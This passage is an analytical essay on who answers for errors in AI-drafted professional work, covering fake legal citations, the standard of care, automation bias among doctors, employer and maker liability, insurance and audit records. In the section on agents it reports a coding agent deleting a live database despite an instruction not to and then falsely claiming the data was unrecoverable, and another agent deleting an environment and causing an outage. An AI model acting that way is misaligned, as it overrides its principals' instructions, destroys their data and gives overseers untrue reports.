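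In October 2026, a boy of 14 was challenging a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, to continue prosecuting him for an offence he had allegedly committed at 11. The senior prosecutor's written reasons referred three times to a 2024 decision called *R v J*, which does not exist. She said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision, but the boy's lawyers argued that the legal principles she had cited were not in that case either. The judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory" but rejected the challenge because they found none of the disputed principles wrong in law (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

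The judges did not explain where *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understands that it came from an AI answer to an internet search. The CPS attributed the error to legal research on the internet. If an AI answer was the source, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI. The document recorded the reasons for a decision that a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed six days later. It was not a court filing, and the CPS did not disclose it to the boy's lawyers for more than five months. The duty to verify is most valuable for documents like this one, which few outsiders see.

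### What courts punish

The consequences for lawyers who cite invented cases vary widely, depending largely on how honest they are afterwards. Castel wrote that the Mata case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up when Avianca first questioned the citations. In July 2026 an Ontario tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months after she used ChatGPT to write a court document with invented cases and then blamed her staff, although she had no staff lawyer at the time. Mach (2026) reports in *‘Out of character’* that the tribunal held that using AI was not misconduct but failing to verify its output was, and that it was more troubled by her lies.

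A federal magistrate judge in California refused in April 2026 to sanction a lawyer over a citation that her opponent called a hallucination. She had corrected the brief promptly and taken steps to prevent a repeat, according to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). Treating honest people more leniently makes sense because it encourages them to report errors early enough to fix them.

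Penalties have also risen as ignorance has become a weaker excuse. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an order for an Illinois firm and its partner to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fakes. *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a New York judge decided to end a trademark case by ruling against a client whose lawyer kept filing false AI-generated citations. The lawyer deserved punishment, but the client had probably never seen the citations.

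English courts have applied the High Court's warnings inconsistently. In *Ayinde*, the judges wrote that admonishment alone would rarely be enough when fake material reaches a court. A year later, the CPS admitted that it had cited two nonexistent cases in an extradition appeal. Legal Cheek reports that it blamed "human error in the failure to verify" them. The judge accepted its apology, and Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* found no sign that he had applied the *Ayinde* guidance on further action. The judges in the boy's case also indicated no further action. If the warning is serious, it has to apply to the state's own lawyers, because their mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

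### When reliance is reasonable

In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in California in January 2026, a lawyer cited a case that did not exist but escaped sanctions. The court found the error inadvertent and the lawyer's conduct neither reckless nor in bad faith. The citation came from Bloomberg Law, a paid legal research service, according to an online database of such decisions kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin.

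Checking has to stop somewhere, so the duty to verify requires a professional to check until she reaches a source that deserves her trust. A lawyer who reads a judgment in a published law report does not compare it with the original, and a doctor does not rerun the trials behind a dosage table.

The source used to check a draft must be independent of it. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of its cases was real, and it answered that the case was available on two well-known legal databases. That answer was worthless as a check because the same model had invented the case. For the same reason, a doctor who doubts an AI scribe's list of medicines should look at the hospital's letter or ask the patient. The scribe's own summary of the same recording would probably repeat any mistake.

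The source also needs a good record on the kind of question she is asking, and a seller's promise is a poor substitute for that record. In 2024 one supplier advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that no supplier had given clear evidence for such claims, and that leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between a sixth and a third of test questions. Those tools are now old, and newer ones may well be much better, but testing is still needed to find out.

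Even a good source is not enough once there is a sign of trouble. Schwartz had such a sign when he searched for a case and could not find it, but the lawyer in *Gharavi* apparently did not.

Lawyers should not take too much reassurance from *Gharavi*, though. The court decided that the lawyer had not been reckless, which is easier to show than that she had been careful. Research services also now put AI answers beside their collections of judgments, so a citation from a trusted service may come from either. A lawyer who copies a citation from an AI summary has not checked the case until she opens the judgment, which would take her a minute.

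### How many cases, and whose

Charlotin, who teaches law students about data and AI in Paris, started his database in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, so he leaves out mere allegations and cannot count fakes that nobody noticed. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. His count for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter, which was then a little over halfway through.

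The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because he finds some decisions late. His total was 712 at the end of December 2025. It is now 2,334, of which 1,390 are from 2026. That leaves 944 from earlier years, so he seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since December. He will probably find more from this autumn too.

Many of the people in Charlotin's database are not professionals. Of the 50 decisions it listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 28 involved people without a lawyer, 21 involved lawyers and one involved a prosecutor. If those proportions held for the whole database, it would contain roughly 1,000 cases involving lawyers or prosecutors. A British list has a higher share of people without a lawyer. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64 of its first 100 entries to people representing themselves and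 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee's list includes suspected and disputed cases, so it is not directly comparable with Charlotin's.

Charlotin thinks this is not many, "all things considered", and credits the decline mainly to better models and tools. He sells software that checks citations, so he has no commercial reason to play the problem down. The cases are falling even though lawyers are using AI more. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford study estimating that about a third of complaints filed by lawyers in one Californian county in 2026 showed AI assistance, up from about 5% in 2024. Such estimates are sensitive to the detector's settings, and one change raised the share flagged in a sample of complaints from roughly 10% to 98%. But the increase is consistent with surveys of lawyers.

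Lee is more worried. He had expected better technology to end the problem by now, and he told the Guardian that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower courts never publish their decisions. Charlotin seems right about invented cases in court, which are rare compared with the number of filings and becoming rarer. But opposing lawyers have every reason to look for mistakes in a court filing, as Avianca's did. Most professional work has no such reader, and nobody keeps a comparable count of its errors.

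Such errors can come to light by luck. In 2025 the Australian government published a report, commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000, on a system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book Rudge had never heard of. The report contained other nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment. The department that commissioned the report said its substance had not changed.

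Even if the recommendations were sound, readers use references to judge them, and the client had paid for research that someone had actually done. The false references got past both Deloitte and the department before a reader who knew the field caught them.

### Errors that survive a quick check

Lawyers and journalists have begun to suggest that subtler errors, such as misdescribed judgments, are replacing invented cases. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* gives an example from competition law, in which an AI system is asked about a company that pays customers to buy only from it. The system correctly identifies the leading judgment and describes the economic test the court examined, but presents the test as compulsory in every such case, although other judgments show that it is not. A lawyer who looked up the leading judgment would find that it exists and discusses the test. She would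 see the mistake only if she knew or searched for the other cases.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how errors in a brief can survive a correction. The lawyer who signed the brief led his firm's AI subcommittee. He had used an AI search tool to help draft and shorten the arguments, and left a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations. When the other side complained of invented quotations, he filed a corrected version the next day. According to Brinsa, this version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

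The judge fined him $2,500. She excused his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 staff, from the joint responsibility that Rule 11 normally imposes. His clients won the case, so the false descriptions apparently did them no harm. But he still breached a duty that applies whatever the result, as the prosecutor did with the invented case.

There is still little evidence that subtle errors are replacing invented cases. Among the 50 January decisions in Charlotin's database, 47 involved invented case law and only 17 involved misrepresented material, and most of those 17 involved both. But these figures reflect what courts notice. Misdescribed cases are harder to catch than invented ones because someone has to read the case, not just search for it, so a rise in subtle errors would be slow to appear in a database of court decisions.

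Perrault, a solicitor who works on tax disputes, expects the costly mistakes to be subtle, such as a clause that looks legally sound but weakens the client's position, or a summary that omits an important qualification. The other party to a contract will not point out such a mistake, because they benefit from it. The client may discover it years later, when she tries to enforce the contract, and then sue her lawyer for negligence.

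### The standard of care

A client who sues a professional for negligence must show that the professional owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused her a loss. The standard of care is the level of skill and caution that the law expects of a competent practitioner. A court can impose a sanction without proof of loss, so a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case may be fined even if the citation did not affect the outcome, though his client would have no loss to claim for.

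English courts judge professional negligence mainly by the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. John Bolam broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper, even if others would act differently. The jury found against Bolam, and courts later extended the test to other professions. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the practice must withstand logical analysis.

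The limit on the Bolam test matters when doctors sign drafts written by AI. Suppose a doctor signs a draft that lists a blood thinner his patient has stopped taking, then shows that many good doctors skim such drafts at the end of a long clinic. Under the Bolam test alone, he might escape liability. But he would struggle to defend the habit logically, because a wrong blood thinner can kill and reading a list of medicines takes seconds. A widespread habit of skimming should not lower the standard of care.

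Perrault argues that courts are applying this standard to AI-assisted work, not creating a new one. Her main example is *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 High Court decision in which material prepared with AI reached the court without adequate checking. The firm apologised and reported itself to its regulator. *Cork* concerned what a firm put before a court, so it is only indirect evidence of how a judge would decide a client's negligence claim. Perrault expects judges in such claims to ask whether a reasonably competent solicitor using the same tools would have spotted the problem. That seems the right question, because competent users know a tool's typical mistakes and look for them.

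### How much checking is enough

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if she skips a precaution that would cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and looking up each takes two minutes. At £200 an hour, the check costs about £130. If each citation has a 1% chance of being fake, the chance of at least one fake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If a fake citation would cost the parties and the court £5,000, the expected loss is about £900, so by Hand's test skipping the check is careless.

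Now suppose a better tool invents only one citation in 10,000. The expected loss falls to about £10, and on these figures the formula no longer requires the check. Courts would still require it, partly because judges have to be able to trust what lawyers tell them. A lawyer who opens a judgment to confirm that it exists can also read the relevant passage, which matters because misdescribed cases may be more common than invented ones. As tools improve, she should spend the time she saves on reading.

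The formula also explains why some outputs need more care than others. A professional can glance at an email confirming a meeting, but she should compare a drug dose, a filing deadline or a tax figure with its source. Perrault points out that AI can quickly copy one mistake into many clients' files. A firm that generates 200 leases from one draft should therefore check that draft more carefully than it would a lease for one client.

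Omissions are harder to catch, because checking what a draft contains will not reveal a judgment or symptom it leaves out. To find one, the professional has to work through the question again independently, which takes up much of the time the tool saved. She can reasonably reserve this for points on which the outcome depends. Solicitors Journal recommends that firms also test each system on the kind of research they want it to do before their lawyers rely on it. Such tests can show where the system tends to leave things out, but they do not replace checking the particular document. An English tax tribunal was stricter in *Elden v HMRC* (2026), imposing extra verification requirements after it received inaccurate case summaries that AI had evidently prepared.

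### Whether refusing a reliable tool could be negligent

The same standard of care could eventually count against professionals who avoid AI. Suppose a client buying an office block asks her lawyer whether any of its 400 leases lets the tenant leave early. He reads a sample of 40, finds nothing and misses a clause in one of the others. A tool that had proved reliable at this task could have searched all 400 in an hour, and he could then have read every clause it flagged. If competent lawyers routinely worked that way, his client could reasonably complain that he should have done the same.

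Courts have accepted this kind of argument before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Lawyers faced a similar question when legal databases went online. *Legal Research and Writing Malpractice* considered whether Canadian courts would require lawyers to research online, and pointed to the depth, accuracy and speed of the commercial databases.

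Perrault thinks responsible use of AI may become part of competent practice. For now, an English professional who declines to use generative AI is fairly safe under the Bolam test, since many responsible practitioners still work without it on any given task. A client who sued would also have to prove that the tool was reliable for that task when the work was done, and that it would have caught the error. Neither good general results nor the seller's advertising would be enough.

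The argument is strongest for searching and comparing large sets of documents, where people tire and a professional can quickly confirm what the tool finds. It is weaker for drafting advice, where checking takes longer and errors are harder to see. Even a professional legally required to use AI would still have to check its output before signing.

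## When checking fails: reviewers, employers and tool makers

A duty to check AI drafts is fair only if people can carry it out. One objection to blaming whoever signed the draft starts from doubts about this:

1. People deserve blame only for what they could reasonably have prevented.
2. Human reviewers cannot reliably catch errors that are rare and fluently written.
3. Many errors in AI drafts are rare and fluently written.
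4. So it is unfair to blame the reviewer alone when such an error gets through.

The conclusion is modest, since the reviewer still has to explain what happened and may share the blame with others. The first premise is the familiar condition that blame requires control, and the third becomes truer as tools improve. The second is a claim about how people behave, which researchers have tested mainly on doctors.

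### How often reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook its errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues that tested for it in doctors reviewing AI drafts. Twenty primary care doctors read 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft. Ninety percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The doctors may have read less carefully than they would for real patients, but at work they would also have had more interruptions.

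Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

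The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice but cannot show whether AI helps overall. Its error rate was also unrealistic, because users would soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong in half of all cases. A tool that is seldom wrong misleads users less often but gives them less reason to be suspicious.

Showing doctors the sources for an AI answer helps, but it can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer dermatology questions alone. The doctors then saw an AI answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When doctors were right and the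 AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

Those last numbers are small, and the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the doctors reconsidering their answers. But these doctors had read the cited passages, as the duty to verify seems to require. The problem was that the tool had chosen the passages, which could be about the right disease without proving the tool's claim. A lawyer who reads only the paragraph that an AI research tool has highlighted runs the same risk.

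People sometimes defer to AI less often than this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who used an image-analysis tool, not a language model, to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made their estimates less accurate when they deferred.

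Reviewers can also be very useful. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, though errors were so common in those drafts that any reviewer would have found some. Doctors also make mistakes without AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used AI for a first or second opinion diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) audited 98 notes written by clinicians and found that every one differed materially from the transcript of the consultation.

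The second premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version is well supported. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* collects published studies in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, and clinicians with the source document beside them caught about half of the omissions. Reviewers who miss that much cannot guarantee an error-free document, although a reviewer may still have been careless in missing a particular error.

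Another AI model can help the reviewer. In a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from a newer ChatGPT model, half of which were again wrong. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined the ratings of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors. An AI checker is weaker at finding what a draft leaves out. The best method in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* flagged a little over a third of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged about 6% of complete ones.

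### Why a better tool can be harder to check

The number of faulty documents that leave an office is the total number of documents, times the share that contain an error, times the share of those errors that reviewers miss. The figures below are invented to illustrate this, and each row assumes 1,000 documents.

| Drafts with an error | Errors the reviewer catches | Faulty documents sent out | Documents read per error found |
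|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 | 25 |
| 2% | 40% | 12 | 125 |
| 1% | 40% | 6 | 250 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 | no errors found |

A firm that moves from the first row to the third sends out fewer faulty documents, even though its reviewers have become much laxer. A client should prefer the third row. But a reviewer there has to read 250 documents to find one error, compared with 25 before. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, finding one error takes nearly 19 hours instead of just under two, so the reviewer's attention could easily drift.

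As the second row shows, a modest improvement in the tool's error rate, from 5% to 2%, results in more faulty documents going out if reviewers relax to the same degree. In the last row, as many faulty documents go out with the best tool and no review as with the worst tool and careful review, so an employer may be tempted to keep a reviewer mainly to have someone's signature.

Some reduction in checking is reasonable as tools improve. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who keeps checking until the harm another minute is likely to prevent no longer justifies the time. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and correcting one that gets out takes 600, checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, an ideal reviewer lets through the same share of faulty drafts however good the tool is, because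 she responds to each improvement by checking for less time.

Misplaced trust upsets this balance. With the same costs, suppose a tool is wrong in more than about 8.5% of drafts and a worker thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per document, but the employer, clients and others together lose 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer received the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it received a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

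The 600 minutes usually fall on a client or patient, so a reviewer who counts only her own time, or a manager who counts only the firm's, will stop checking too early. In the same model, it takes 352 checked drafts with no errors to show with 95% confidence that a tool is good enough to leave unchecked.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a person who is blamed for a system's failure, despite having had little control over it, to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system while the nearest person takes the blame.

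One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. The operators had made a serious mistake, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident. Two weeks later a front-page headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

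A more recent case is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television programme. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving and relied on one person to watch the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was to blame, but she was also the last safeguard in a system that others had designed badly. Elish's idea is most useful in such cases, because it lets us examine the designers' role without claiming that the operator was innocent.

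A lawyer who files an invented case does not fit the description. A doctor who had no reason to doubt a misheard dose comes closer, and the 20 doctors who edited AI replies fall somewhere in between. If at least 13 of 20 competent doctors miss the same error, a patient would struggle to show that her own doctor fell below the ordinary standard. That standard may be too low, but the more people who would make a mistake, the easier it is for whoever set up the system to foresee it. A clinic manager who knows these figures and still relies only on a quick read by one tired doctor has the control and foresight that the doctor partly lacks.

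### What employers answer for

Employers choose the tools, how much time to allow for checking, and what to reward. Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask the same AI model for a one-page brief. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. A firm that records only time will conclude that the second is the better worker.

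American courts have begun to consider how far an employer's precautions protect it. The fullest discussion is in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, were defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added five false citations to two motions without checking them. William Cranford, who had drafted the motions, read the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, let his name appear on both motions after only scanning one and not reviewing the other.

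Judge Manasco removed all three from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to their licensing authorities. She also ordered them to give a copy of her decision to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases. She thought the fines other courts had imposed were plainly not deterring lawyers. Some lawyers disagree, and EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* argues for more calibrated penalties.

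Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow itself, concluding that the firm had acted reasonably both before and after the error. In June 2023 it had warned its lawyers that AI could produce convincing falsehoods, and had required written permission and full checks for AI research. After the error came to light, it hired another firm, where 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in earlier filings and found no more fakes.

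The case protects employers less than it seems to. Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible, but not for motions about the exchange of evidence, which both of these were. Manasco therefore used the court's general power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or something close to it. If the citations had been in another kind of motion, Butler Snow would have had to show "exceptional circumstances" to avoid joint responsibility.

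The firm's written policy also did not address the habit that let the fakes through. By Lunsford's account, a lawyer in the group was not expected to check citations that a senior colleague had added. Lunsford had never been asked for permission to use ChatGPT, nearly two years after the firm introduced the rule requiring it. The firm had no policy on whose names should appear on a filing, and its general counsel accepted that it needed to tell junior lawyers to verify even work from senior colleagues. Cranford and Lunsford were not crumple zones, because a spot check would have exposed the fakes. But a policy that only tells people to check is weak evidence that an employer has done its part. Butler Snow's promised remedy, a review of every citation before filing, is better because it does not depend on each lawyer remembering the policy.

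An employer that escapes a sanction may still be liable. In most legal systems, an employer must compensate people whom its employees negligently harm in the course of their work, however good its policies are. A client who lost money because of an AI error in a brief could still claim from the firm.

### Code that nobody has checked, and agents that act

Software projects face the same problem on a larger scale, because a change that a contributor generates in minutes can take an experienced programmer hours to review. Several large projects have responded by making the person who submits code answerable for it. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers, allows AI-assisted contributions, but its documentation bars AI agents from adding the line that certifies a contribution. A human submitter must review the code, add that line and take full responsibility.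 LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, requires contributors to read and understand AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to review it.

These rules make the submitter check the code first, because he can do it with the least effort, before volunteers spend time on it. They work less well if he cannot understand the code, but in that case he should not submit it. For AI-enabled software in general, Mao and colleagues similarly require that at least one person keep both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it.

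Agents can do damage before any such review. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a business network for software founders, was building an application with an agent made by the company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

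Lemkin gave a clear instruction, but an instruction is only more text for the model to process and does not restrict what the agent can do. A technical limit on what the agent could reach would have stopped the deletion, but Lemkin had little power to set one. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate the databases used to build an application from those used to run it. This was an ordinary precaution in software long before AI agents existed, and Replit had been far better placed than its customer to take it.

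In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services after engineers let it make changes. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", because an engineer had broader permissions than he should have had. That may be correct about the immediate cause, but the headlines Elish discusses described the operators at Three Mile Island in almost the same way. Amazon had built and deployed the agent and employed the engineer, and it afterwards required a colleague's review before anyone could get access to live systems.

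### What tool makers answer for

Companies that sell generative AI usually write their contracts so that the user carries the risk. OpenAI, for example, tells individual users in its American terms to check the accuracy of output and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. It caps its liability at $100 or the amount the user paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. Professionals who accept such terms may owe a client far more than they can recover from the maker. Firms that buy tools for many employees can sometimes negotiate better terms.

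A contract mainly binds the people who agreed to it. A patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe has accepted no terms from its manufacturer, so she may sue the company directly, but she has to prove that the company's carelessness caused her injury without access to the software or the test results. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 partly to help people in this position. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year.

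The proposal's withdrawal matters less for professional drafting than it might seem, because its introductory text excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice and a human then made the decision. The rationale was that the harm could be traced to the human's act. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note seems to fall under this exclusion. But the exclusion assumed that the doctor's judgement would protect the patient from the software's errors, and research on automation bias calls that assumption into question.

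The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers cannot contract out of their liability to the injured person, and they remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce.

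The directive protects some clients of professionals much better than others. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. A patient who bled after an AI scribe listed the wrong medicine could bring a claim. A company could not, whether it paid a penalty because its accountant relied on a chatbot or lost its customer records because its coding agent wiped them. A baker trading in his own name could not claim for such a penalty either, because he would have lost only money.

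Even the patient might face the defence that information, unlike software, is not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader whose skin reacted badly could not claim for a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the paper. A chatbot maker could argue the same about a wrong dose in an answer. The reply should be that a newspaper only carries its author's advice, whereas a language model produces the advice itself, so bad advice is a fault in how the model works. Courts have yet to decide the question, but that reply is stronger for a scribe, whose whole purpose is to record accurately, than for a general chatbot.

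### Insurers

Professionals buy insurance against claims by their clients, so insurers will often decide in practice whether anyone pays. Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered them clauses for general business policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Those policies seldom cover bad professional advice, so a broader exclusion written by the insurer W. R. Berkley matters more to professionals. It can remove claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI from professional liability cover. A lawyer whose policy has such a clause could lose her cover for an entire claim because she used a chatbot for a small part of the work.

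Other insurers sell cover for AI itself. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. It pays if a tool performs markedly worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It would not pay for the mistakes the tool was already expected to make. Reviewers are supposed to catch those, so they or their ordinary insurers would bear the cost of any they missed.

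Early losses give little guidance on how insurers will treat client claims, because many of the known costs are court fines, refunded fees (such as Deloitte's in Australia) and internal investigations (such as Butler Snow's). Professional policies commonly exclude fines and returned fees. The first large client claims will test the new exclusions, and insurers have an interest in reading "use of AI" broadly.

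### How mock jurors assign blame

The law should not encourage reviewers to defer too readily to AI, but experiments with members of the public suggest that it might. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to imagine that they were jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

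In the brain bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. When an AI tool had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, the figure was 73%. When the tool had also missed the bleed, it was 50%, not reliably different from the result without AI. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the tool therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who makes the same mistake without AI. A cautious radiologist might start to report everything the tool flags, including findings she believes are false, and patients would undergo needless scans and biopsies.

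Telling participants the tool's error rates changed their verdicts. When they learned that half of the tool's alarms were false, only 49% sided with the patient whose radiologist had overruled the tool. When they learned that the tool wrongly cleared 1% of scans, only 34% sided with the patient whose radiologist had agreed with it. The effect was smaller in the cancer case but in the same direction.

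The pattern was somewhat different for treatment decisions. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor whose choice of drug dose harmed a patient, and asked 2,000 American adults whether a reasonable doctor could have made that choice. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, the doctor gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose.

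Both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Outside the United States, judges decide most such claims alone. But lawyers settle many cases based on what they expect a jury would do, so even jurors' crude intuitions about overruling an AI could influence how doctors practise.

### Records that show who did what

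The juror experiments suggest that a professional who disagreed with a tool should be able to prove how often the tool was wrong. A client who suffers harm needs different evidence, showing whether the error came from the tool, the reviewer or the instructions they worked under. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and concluded that deployments routinely lack a named person who answers for them, a traceable record of how an output was produced and a defined way to get it corrected. Researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the tool.

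The firm should keep the draft the tool produced, because a model's answers vary and suppliers change their models after release, so nobody can recreate it later. It should also record the model's version, the material the model received and the document as signed. Comparing the draft with the signed document then shows what the reviewer changed. For an agent, the record should also include what it had permission to do, every action it took and who approved each one. Software other than the agent has to make this log, because a model's explanation of its own conduct is generated text and can be false. Lemkin's agent, for example, gave him a false account of whether he could recover his data.

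The share of errors that reviewers miss is the hardest figure to record, because undetected errors are not counted. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a harmless bag and record whether the screener spots it. An employer could similarly plant errors in a few drafts and use software to remove any that remain before the documents are sent out. This would measure how well the checking works, and giving reviewers errors to find should help keep them alert when the tool is rarely wrong.

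Records can be used against the reviewer. Suppose the log shows that the doctor had the AI-drafted note with the wrong blood thinner open for eight seconds before he signed it. Taken alone, the log makes him look like the only person at fault. The practice's appointment list would show how many patients he saw that day, and the manufacturer's test results would show how often the scribe misheard accents like his patient's. If the law lets the patient obtain only the log, the doctor will probably take most of the blame.

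## Fairness to the people whom AI-generated documents describe

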